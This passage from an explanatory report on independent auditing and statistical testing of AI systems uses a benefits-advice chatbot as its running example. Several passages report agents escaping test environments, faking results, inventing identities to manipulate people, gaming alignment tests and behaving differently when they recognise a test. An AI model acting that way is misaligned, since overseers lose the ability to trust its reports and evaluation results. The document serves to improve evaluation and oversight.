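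| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | Greater confidence than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to expose serious deception by the company | Assurance that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline because auditors can already do it, so a developer can't refuse on the grounds that the methods don't exist. They want AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. Tests of one system can miss risks from weak security, poor decisions about safety or AI used only inside the company, and those risks grow as models become more capable.

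Only AAL-4 rules out serious deception, so even an AAL-2 report depends partly on the company's honesty. An auditor could read every incident in a log and not know that someone had deleted the worst ones. The levels are meant for the largest developers and would be excessive for the benefits assistant's supplier, but the assessor can still mark which facts it checked and which it accepted from the supplier.

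### Why access isn't evidence

Brookings distinguishes access from evidence. An assessor could spend a month in the supplier's offices, read everything and report that the staff take safety seriously, but the agency would still know nothing about the error rate. To turn access into evidence, the assessor needs a definite claim and a test that the claim could fail. The 1% limit gives the benefits assessor such a claim.

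Auditors may not yet have what they need to assess the gravest risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing before the science is ready. She writes that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on published alignment tests may only mean that the models learned to game them in training. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine.

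An assessor's conclusions are difficult to check when the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

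More access may also make an assessor less independent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and giving them access comparable to that of internal risk teams. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the proposal a recipe for "cultural capture". Short postings would reduce this risk, as would having the findings signed off by a colleague who has never worked at the company.

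A signed contract can also give assessors less access than the company promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, and in November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

### Testing a company's record of misbehaviour

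METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks. One source of information is a developer's own record of misbehaviour, which an assessor could survey and then test to see whether it understates the risk. Each stage needs different access. An assessor can do the survey with incident records and someone to explain them, but testing the record requires being able to look for cases the developer missed.

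The benefits assistant shows why the survey isn't enough. Tenants rarely complain about advice they don't know is wrong, so the agency's log can understate the errors. If the log contains 40 complaints about wrong advice in a month, that suggests the assistant fails one tenant in 5,000. But if the assessor reads 1,000 conversations chosen at random and finds materially wrong advice in eight, the likely total for the month is about 1,600, or 40 times the number logged.

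This method is harder to apply to a leading developer, since the behaviour that matters most may be rare and the agents may conceal it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The problem therefore extends beyond one case, but the count doesn't measure how common it is, and a company with many entries may simply look harder. The Decoder reports that, for the worst incidents, METR wants independent investigators who can study the training data and run the same models. They could then find out whether a failure recurs and perhaps what caused it, which a written incident report seldom settles.

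### Protecting secrets

The supplier has good reasons to limit access. A rival could use the supplier's weights, and anyone who knew the filter's rules could write messages that evade them. The agency's transcripts also contain tenants' addresses and incomes.

One option is a *secure room*, where assessors read documents or run tests on the supplier's premises and take no copies away. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material there, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Restricting access makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer people to spot mistakes. If two of the benefits assessor's six staff may enter the room, the other four must rely on those two. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation in principle but consider it unfeasible for now.

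With *remote testing*, the assessor sends a test to the machine that holds the model and gets back only the results. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, can keep the assessor from copying the model and the supplier from reading the test questions. The assessor also needs proof that the machine ran the right model and the agreed test. Setting this up takes specialist engineers. If each new analysis needs approval, assessors can't easily follow up a surprising result. Some systems also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results to protect individual records. Noise that changes a count of conversations by about three hardly affects a count of 200 but could make a count of four useless.

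*Staged disclosure* gives different readers different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or a redacted version. The public then has to trust the people who saw the full report. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. A summary written by the developer's own model could miss the same things the model misses, just as a grader built on the supplier's model would.

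Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The benefits agency should ask how its assessor will store transcripts, who can open them and when it will delete them.

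### Contract terms

The agency can draw on published work when it writes the contract. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. For the benefits assistant, the main terms might be:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks of testing, starting when all the agreed access works; any outage extends the deadline |
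| Compute | Enough capacity for 6,000 conversations, plus repeats if the supplier's systems fail |
| Version | Release 1.0 stays unchanged during the test, and the supplier keeps a working copy for a year |
| Publication | The supplier has ten working days to correct facts and request redactions, with a written reason for each |
| Disputes | Two housing specialists chosen by both sides mark contested answers; if they disagree, the report gives both views |
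| Safety | Separate test records, no unapproved outside connections and a named person who can stop the test |

An assessor can lose weeks to ordinary usage limits. If the test conversations average eight messages, the assessor has to send 48,000 messages. At a limit of 50 an hour on a single account, that would take 40 days of nonstop testing, which is almost all of the six weeks, and the advisers would still have to mark the last answers.

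*Version pinning* means the supplier keeps the tested version unchanged. Without it, the supplier might update the model halfway through testing. If the old version gives materially wrong advice in 0.6% of conversations and the new one in 1.4%, testing each equally often would give an average of 1.0%. The assistant would appear to meet its limit, though the version tenants will use does not. The supplier also needs to keep a working copy so that the assessor can rerun contested conversations later.

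An assessor's right to publish is weaker if the supplier can redact whatever it likes. Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. For the high-access assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The agency should insist on at least the same right for its assessor, and should have its own unredacted copy of the report. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and the supplier should accept the same rule. If the supplier refuses to provide a record it had agreed to share, the assessor should say so in the report and treat the related claim as unsupported.

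Tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. The benefits assistant can book calls with advisers, so if one test conversation in 20 ends in a booking, the assessor will take 300 appointments from real tenants. The agency can send most of these bookings to a separate calendar and leave a few in the real one to check that advisers call back.

Agents that can act on other people's systems need much stricter conditions. In July 2026, agents in a UK AI Security Institute security test invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people (Moody, 2026). Moody counts this among three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions. An assessor may have good reason to remove a model's safeguards, but should then confine the model to copies of the sites and accounts it needs. Someone should watch the test as it runs, and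 the contract should name who will warn outsiders if anything escapes.

The assessor also needs protection, because trying to trick a chatbot can break its terms of service. Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. Until the law provides them, the supplier can promise in the contract not to sue the assessor or suspend its accounts over agreed tests. The assessor would lose that protection if it ignored the safety terms.

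## Building tests and calibrating them

The start-up and the university group now have six weeks and capacity for 6,000 conversations. Before testing the assistant against its 1% limit, the assessor has to decide what its test tenants will ask, how they will write and who will mark the answers.

### From a line in the scope to a test

The assessor first writes out the measurand in full. For English, it is the share of in-scope conversations with Release 1.0 that leave a tenant with materially wrong advice, as the scope defines it. Spanish has its own measurand with the same wording. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to write such a definition before they run any tests and to state what it leaves out. NAAIMES is a network of government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU.

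The assistant has no users yet, so the assessor has to use the agency's phone calls, letters and website searches to estimate what tenants will ask. If 30% of callers ask how the agency works out the amount, about 30% of the test conversations should include that question. The test tenants should also write as real ones do, leaving out facts, misspelling words and changing the subject. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation*, most testers treat this kind of variety as noise, though it can determine whether a deployment succeeds.

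A sample in those proportions will contain few of the rare cases that are most likely to go wrong. Suppose 2% of tenants have a lodger, and the assistant gets 5% of their conversations wrong and 0.7% of the rest. In 3,000 conversations, only 60 would involve a lodger, and about three of those would go wrong. The assessor could learn more about these cases by making 600 of the 3,000 about lodgers, but would then have to give them less weight in the overall rate. The correct rate is 0.98 × 0.7% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.79%. Without the weights, the assessor would get 1.56% and fail an assistant that meets its limit.

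Hostile cases need a separate score. Some people will claim to be benefits staff, insist on a rule that doesn't exist or paste in text containing instructions for the assistant. Nobody knows how often they will do this, so the assessor can't know how much weight to give these conversations in the error rate. It can instead report how many attempts worked and what the assistant did. The limit on advice in out-of-scope conversations also needs its own test cases, such as a conversation in which a tenant first mentions an eviction notice in the tenth message.

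To mark a conversation, a grader needs the facts about the household, the right answer under the regulations and the definition of "materially wrong". The university group's two advisers can try out the grading rule by marking the same 100 trial conversations separately. Wherever they disagree, the assessor should rewrite the rule before the real test, because changing it afterwards could change the result.

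The assessor also has to keep the model version and settings constant throughout the test. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The test should use the settings that tenants will get. NAAIMES notes that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, and that two hosting companies can run the same model with materially different results, so the assessor should record the host as well as the model version. The assessor should also run perhaps 50 conversations to find faults before starting the rest.

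### Validity and repeatability

A multiple-choice exam on housing benefit would be much cheaper, since simple software could mark it in seconds. But it would have poor construct validity as a measure of wrong advice, because tenants don't choose from four answers and the exam wouldn't show whether the assistant asks about lodgers when a tenant forgets to mention one.

Automated marking makes this mistake tempting because it favours whatever a machine can score. According to Executive Gov's summary of a draft NIST guide, automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers. The benefit amounts fit that description fairly well, but the conversations don't.

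The agency could check the test's validity by comparing its results with what people do. It could invite 200 tenants to try the assistant, then ask them which documents they would send and how much money they expected. If the assistant passed the test but many tenants got these wrong, the grading rule would be missing a problem, such as answers that are correct but too long to follow.

A test can also be invalid because it omits part of what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the abilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Over 90% of the relevant coverage concerned made-up facts or reliable performance, and none concerned evading human oversight.

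*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same team repeats a test under the same conditions within a short time. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when another laboratory does the test with its own staff and equipment. A test can be repeatable and reproducible and still be invalid, as the multiple-choice exam would be.

### Joint testing by government institutes

Government institutes have some experience comparing their test results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises by the network that is now NAAIMES.

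In a pilot in November 2024, three institutes ran the same school mathematics test on the same model and got scores that differed by more than 5 percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from a reply and how long a reply it allowed. The scores agreed after the institutes fixed both. Finding the cause required comparing code and transcripts. An error of that size would make a test against a 1% limit useless.

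In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise that examined whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise, this time on agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of personal information and another on hacking.

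For the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. People and two other models graded the agents' actions. One model's grades differed from the human grades on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Differences were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When the grades differed, the models were usually too lenient. One model recorded that an agent had started a harmful task but still classed the outcome as an outright refusal.

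People sometimes disagreed too, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing identifying details. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions for each task before marking starts.

For the hacking part, institutes from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU had two models try each task ten times. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. Two laboratories that tried each task once could easily report different lists of solved tasks, even with identical equipment. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The benefits assessor could repeat 100 conversations five times each to learn how often the same question gets both right and wrong advice.

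These exercises are weaker evidence about reproducibility than one might expect from the number of countries involved. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks and marked results in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. In the main fraud and leakage test, a mistake in Singapore's set-up would have affected every country's results, and each result came from a single run.

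More joint work may follow. The network completed its guide to automated testing around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Without waiting for governments, the benefits agency could have the university group use its own software to rerun 500 of the start-up's conversations, following only the written instructions.

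### What could serve as a reference standard

A set of transcripts with agreed verdicts, like the one for the railway's chatbot, is the nearest equivalent to a measurement standard, since no institute keeps a standard unit of wrong advice. The assessor can check its grading software against the two advisers, the advisers against a panel of senior specialists, and the panel against the regulations and past appeal rulings. This chain of checks ends with the law, unlike the chain used to calibrate weights, so some of the reference verdicts will become wrong when the law changes, and a neighbouring country can't use them.

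A public body could also keep test data that developers never see. NIST (2026) began its AI Technology Evaluation in July and will publish the dataset, task, metric, scores and uncertainty for each model. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the data are exclusive to the programme. This should make scores easier to compare and harder to inflate, but the dataset may still contain the wrong questions or an incorrect answer key.

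Another option is a reference model, a downloadable model that never changes. Each laboratory would test it before testing anything else, and an unusual score would point to a fault in that laboratory's set-up. This would have exposed the software differences in the 2024 pilot. It can't reveal a mistake that all the laboratories make.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 specialists discussed, describes better metrology for AI risk as an important open problem. It predicts that precise measurements will reduce the need for large safety margins.

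Measurement theorists want firmer foundations. Perrier proposes that a number should count as a measurement only if it preserves some real relation between the things measured. What one may do with the number then depends on its scale:

- On a *nominal* scale, numbers or names only sort things into kinds, such as types of model.
- On an *ordinal* scale, they give an order. A leaderboard shows that one model beat another, but not by how much.
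- On an *interval* scale, differences have a meaning but zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius.
- On a *ratio* scale, zero means none, so one can say that a value is twice another.

The assistant's error rate is on a ratio scale, because a rate of 2% means twice as many bad conversations as 1%. A safety score usually isn't, so 80 doesn't mean twice as safe as 40. Perrier proposes using methods from psychology to build interval scales for abilities that can't be observed directly. *Item response theory*, for instance, estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

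Perrier acknowledges limits to the proposal. If one model is better at arithmetic and another at law, there may be no single ranking of their ability. Outsiders may also see only a system's answers. For now, the theory is more useful for ruling out bad comparisons than for producing new measurements.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes replacing single scores with a profile of traits, such as how easily a user can talk a model out of a correct answer. It calls for testers to vary the probes constantly, because a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" without getting better at judging when it is wrong. A profile could help the benefits agency find out why the assistant fails, but the agency would still need to show that each trait stays stable when the wording changes and set a limit for each trait that mattered.

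### How errors compound in tests of agents

Tests of agents have more places to go wrong because software often writes the tasks, plays the user and marks the result. Caban combines these three stages in one formula:

*V*_total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

*V*₁ is how well the tasks represent the work the test is meant to cover, *V*₂ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and *V*₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

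There is good evidence of problems at each stage. In one popular test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. In another study that Caban cites, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were politer than real people and asked more questions. They also predicted some groups' experience badly, with a calibration error of 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7% for speakers of standard American English.

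Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban's broader claim, that the measure was wrong, incomplete or missing in about 80% of the papers, is less certain. Caban had three AI models repeat the classification, and the four estimates ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban also reports that agreement on what counted as misuse was below the paper's own minimum for exploratory work.

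Caban presents the multiplication as a rule of thumb, and it assumes that problems at one stage are unrelated to problems at another. The three values are also different kinds of statistic, so it's unclear what their product measures. Caban couldn't calculate the product for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups because none had a suitable figure for grading.

The formula also treats every error as lost information, but an assessor who knows how often a grader errs can correct for those errors. A total of 42% therefore doesn't mean that a score is 42% right. The formula is more useful as a reminder to check all three stages, since even a perfect grader can't make up for unrealistic tasks.

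The benefits test has the same three stages if software plays most of the tenants. To check the simulation, the assessor could have 300 real people act out the same household circumstances. With an error rate near 1%, their conversations would contain about three errors, too few to compare error rates usefully. Comparing behaviour would be better, such as how often real and simulated tenants forget to mention a lodger and how many messages they send.

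### Calibrating an automated grader

If an adviser takes five minutes to mark a conversation, 6,000 conversations will take 500 hours. The assessor therefore wants most of the marking done by software built on a different model family from the supplier's. Two figures describe the software's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of materially wrong conversations it flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable conversations it leaves alone.

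The flagged conversations are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

Flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity and flags 1.2% of conversations. The true rate is (0.012 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.88%, and the assistant seems to meet its limit. If the specificity is instead 99.8%, meaning the grader wrongly flags two acceptable conversations in 1,000 rather than five, the true rate is 1.25% and the assistant seems to fail.

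The assessor measures the grader's two error rates by giving it conversations that the advisers have already marked. The advisers should mark them without seeing the grader's verdicts. A thousand acceptable conversations are too few to reliably distinguish a grader that correctly passes 99.5% of such conversations from one that passes 99.8%, because a grader expected to raise two false alarms could raise five by chance.

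The advisers can correct for false alarms with less work by reading every flagged conversation. If the grader flags 1.2% of 6,000 conversations, they have 72 to read. They will find about 42 real errors if the specificity is 99.5%, and about 60 if it is 99.8%. Dividing either count by the sensitivity and then by 6,000 gives the same rate as before, and the advisers don't need to know the specificity in advance.

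Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed errors, of which there would be 11 to 15 in this example, are scattered among the other 5,928 conversations. The advisers would have to read roughly 400 to 560 unflagged conversations to find each one. The assessor could instead collect errors from earlier versions of the assistant, or make some by altering correct answers. Altered answers may be easier to spot than natural mistakes, which would overstate the grader's sensitivity. If the grader catches only 60% of errors, 42 confirmed errors imply a true rate of about 1.17% instead of 0.88%.

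Simple agreement with the advisers is a poor guide. If 1% of conversations are materially wrong, a grader that never flags anything will agree with the advisers 99% of the time. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The grader that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. In the example above, the grader with 99.5% specificity agrees with the advisers 99.3% of the time but has a kappa of only 0.67. With 99.8% specificity, its kappa is about 0.82. For grading that decides whether a system may be deployed, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that is nearly equal to kappa when two graders give yes-or-no verdicts. An assessor still needs sensitivity and specificity, because kappa alone doesn't distinguish a lenient grader from a harsh one.

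A panel of AI graders can do worse than a single one. In one study that Caban cites, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. Agreement with human marks was 0.567 for a single AI grader, 0.432 for a panel of three, and 0.049 for software that looked for matching text, which is little better than chance.

The advisers serve as the reference, but they make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark 0.3% of acceptable conversations as materially wrong, they add about 0.3 percentage points to the measured rate. A second adviser should check every conversation that the first marks as wrong, and some that the first marks as acceptable.

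The differences between languages in the joint exercise suggest that calibrating a grader in English doesn't carry over to Spanish. The assessor should also repeat the calibration whenever the grader's model or instructions change. If the assessor improves the instructions by studying a batch of transcripts, it needs a fresh batch to measure the result, because the grader will appear more accurate on the transcripts used to improve its instructions.

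### Weak elicitation, leaked questions and test recognition

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by improving the instructions or giving it more time and better tools. Weak elicitation makes a model seem less capable than it is. An assessor can look for this by reading the failed attempts, because a model that misunderstood the format or reached its text limit may still be able to do the task. The assessor can also raise the limits and see whether the score rises. When the institutes in the hacking exercise doubled the text allowance for one agent that kept running out, its success rate barely changed, so the allowance probably wasn't the cause of its failures.

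Too much tuning inflates the score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 100 questions, and each set has a true success rate of 50%. The best will score about 59% by luck. To avoid this, NAAIMES advises dividing the questions into three groups. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune on 70% to 80% of the set, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. They can change these shares if the set is large.

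For the benefits assistant, the assessor wants to measure ordinary performance, not the best possible. If the test tenants state every fact clearly, the advice will look better than what real tenants will get.

*Leaked questions* can change a verdict. If 30% of the questions have leaked into the training data and the assistant makes no mistakes on those, an error rate of 1.4% on the rest will produce an overall rate of 0.98%, and the assistant will pass. The usual check is to write new questions of equal difficulty and compare the scores. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take thousands of new questions, so it's better to prevent leaks. Even private questions reach the supplier's computers during a test, so the contract should forbid the supplier from training on them. The agency should also replace its private set of 500 questions from time to time.

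Agents can also find an answer during the test by searching the web or opening a solution file left in the test environment. This makes them look more capable than they are. Assessors can block internet access where the task doesn't need it and read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones.

*Test recognition* makes a result misleading if the model behaves differently when it notices signs of a test. Suppose the assistant recognises half of the test conversations and gives materially wrong advice in 0.4% of those and 1.3% of the others. The measured error rate will be 0.85%, but tenants will get materially wrong advice in 1.3% of their conversations.

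Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In the fraud exercise, one agent complied with a request to invent an identity and apply for a social security number, and described the task as a simulation. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. Seah and colleagues gave two models 156 tasks each in English and found at least two cases of apparent awareness for one model and five for the other. Those counts come from models tested in 2025 and include only awareness that showed in the transcripts, so they don't show that newer models rarely recognize tests.

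An assessor can search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. It helps to remove obvious clues, such as test tenants who all write perfect English or send their messages at exact intervals. The assessor can also tell the assistant, in a randomly chosen half of the conversations, that it is being tested. Difficult questions work best, because a few hundred conversations are enough to detect a drop in the error rate from 20% to 10%, while detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes thousands. If the announcement makes a difference, the assessor knows that the assistant can behave differently when it believes it is being tested. If it makes no difference, the assistant may already have recognised that the other conversations were tests.

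## Reporting uncertainty and deciding whether a system passes

The assessor spends 2,000 of its 6,000 conversations on in-scope questions in English, each about a different household. The two advisers mark every one and find materially wrong advice in 12 (0.6%). That is below the 1% limit, but another 2,000 conversations could easily have produced 8 errors or 18. Before the agency calls 0.6% a pass, it needs to know how far the true rate might be from that figure and decide what chance of a wrong decision it will accept.

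### What a confidence interval covers

A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. It usually allows for only some of the things that could be wrong with a test, though readers often assume it allows for all of them.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Does the usual interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled cases | Another 2,000 households would have easier or harder problems | Yes, if the assessor drew the cases at random |
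| Repeated runs | The assistant answers the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time | Yes, if each case runs once |
| Grading | Both advisers misread the rule on lodgers | No |
| Test versus use | Real tenants leave out facts that test tenants mention | No |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total variance into the variance from sampling questions and the variance in a model's answers to the same question. Suppose the assistant always gets the same 12 of 2,000 households wrong. An assessor who repeated the test ten times would get an error rate of 0.6% every time and might think the result was exact, yet 2,000 new households would probably give a different figure. Evaluators who rerun a fixed set of questions and report only the spread of the scores leave out the variance from sampling questions.

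NIST drew a similar distinction in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the questions in the test and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the wider population of similar questions. The benefits agency needs the generalized figure, which has a wider interval, because tenants will bring problems that aren't in the test. In NIST's results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who paid extra for the model with the higher score might have got one that was no more accurate on new questions.

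Keller and colleagues also demonstrate *generalised linear mixed models*, which estimate how able each AI model is and how hard each question is. In tests of 22 leading models, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, though it requires more assumptions. It would help less with the benefits assistant, since 12 errors provide very little information about which households' cases are hard.

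Mistakes in grading and unrealistic test tenants don't average out as the sample grows. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a metrology guide to pass-or-fail decisions, assumes the measurer has already corrected for known errors of this kind, such as the share of wrong answers that grading software misses. Unrealistic tenants are harder to correct for. Caban cites a study in which simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than they really were, so an assessor can't assume the bias always runs in the same direction.

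### Twelve errors, two verdicts

The usual 95% interval is *two-sided*, meaning it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 12 errors in 2,000, it runs from about 0.31% to 1.05%. Its upper end is above 1%, so the assistant fails.

A *one-sided* 95% bound puts the whole 5% at the end that matters to the agency, since no tenant suffers if the true rate is lower than reported. The one-sided upper bound is about 0.97%, so the assistant passes. This bound is the error rate *p* at which a test would find 12 or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

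Pr(12 or fewer errors in 2,000, if the true rate is *p*) = 0.05

Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 gives the upper end of the two-sided interval. An assistant can make up to 12 errors and still pass under the one-sided rule, or up to 11 under the two-sided rule.

The agency could defend either rule only if it chose before seeing the result, because afterwards the supplier would argue for one and a tenants' group for the other. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for accredited laboratories, calls for the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before measurement begins. The laboratory may offer several rules, but the customer chooses, because the customer bears the risk of relying on the verdict.

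The rule should also specify the formula for the interval. A common shortcut for the upper end of the two-sided interval is to add 1.96 standard errors to the measured rate. This gives 0.94%, so the assistant passes after all. But the shortcut treats the uncertainty as equal on both sides of the measured rate, which is a poor assumption with only 12 errors.

A separate NIST draft on automated benchmarks recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. The benefits assessor could follow that advice and still be able to choose between verdicts.

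### Five wordings of the same case

To save time, the assessor could write 400 household situations in five wordings each, instead of writing 2,000 situations and working out the right answer to each. It might again find 12 errors in 2,000 conversations, but if the assistant misunderstands a situation in one wording, it is more likely to misunderstand it in the others. The 2,000 conversations therefore contain less information than 2,000 separate situations would.

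The *design effect* is the factor by which this inflates the variance, and it has the same form as the correction for graders that share mistakes:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between results for the same situation. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.125, the design effect is 1.5. Dividing both the errors and the conversations by 1.5 gives the equivalent of 8 errors in about 1,333 conversations. The measured rate is still 0.6%, but the one-sided bound rises to about 1.08%. The assistant therefore fails, though it could have passed with 10 errors before the adjustment.

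The correlation is hard to estimate from so few errors. A value of 0.125 corresponds to about three pairs of errors that share a situation. A single situation produces three pairs if the system errs on three of its five wordings, and errors on all five would raise the estimate to about 0.4. The assessor should therefore agree a cautious value in advance or use separate situations.

Many published results ignore this problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with working out the statistics for AI tests. Standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as those that don't. If they were three times as large, the design effect would be nine, and 2,000 conversations would provide about as much information as 222 independent ones.

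Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation for AI agents by running most of them 64 times on each question. On a test that requires reasoning and tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.30, the bound for the benefits assistant would be about 1.22%. The agency shouldn't use these values directly, because they come from identical repeats of difficult research questions rather than rewordings of housing questions. Still, 0.125 doesn't seem especially pessimistic by comparison.

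For a fixed number of runs, more questions are better than more repeats. With *n* questions and *T* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

Variance = σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / (*nT*)

The first term comes from differences between questions and the second from differences between runs of the same question. If the total number of runs, *nT*, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only adding questions will reduce the first. In an example where questions differ five times as much as runs do, Mustahsan and colleagues find that 100 questions with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each. But the first formula they recommend for an error bar treats every run as independent, which would hide this difference.

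Repeats are more useful for comparing two assistants on the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions affects both scores and much of that effect cancels out. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If evaluators treat the scores as separate tests, the models must differ by about 11 percentage points for evaluators to tell them apart. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. An agency choosing between suppliers should therefore give each supplier's assistant the same cases.

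### Guard bands and wrong decisions

Inspectors who check shop scales must also decide from imperfect measurements. Under their simplest rule, *simple acceptance*, they pass anything whose measured value is within the limit. The rule is also called *shared risk*, because the producer and the consumer share the consequences of wrong decisions. If the measured value is exactly on the limit, the chance that the true value is over it can be as high as 50%.

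A *guard band* is the gap between the limit and a stricter acceptance limit. The one-sided rule for the assistant creates a guard band of 0.4 percentage points, since the limit is 1% and the highest measured rate that passes is 0.6%. ILAC expresses the width of a guard band as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty, *U*, which is usually two standard errors. A band as wide as *U* keeps the risk of accepting a bad item below 2.5%, and a band of 0.83*U* keeps it below 5%. These two bands correspond roughly to the two-sided and one-sided rules, respectively.

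A guard band makes it less likely that tenants get an assistant that exceeds the error limit, but more likely that a supplier's assistant fails even though it meets the limit. The table shows how often assistants with different true error rates would pass a test of 2,000 separate cases.

| True error rate | Simple acceptance (up to 20 errors) | One-sided rule (up to 12 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Over 99% | 94% |
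| 0.6% | 99% | 58% |
| 0.8% | 87% | 19% |
| 1.0% | 56% | 4% |
| 1.2% | 24% | Under 1% |

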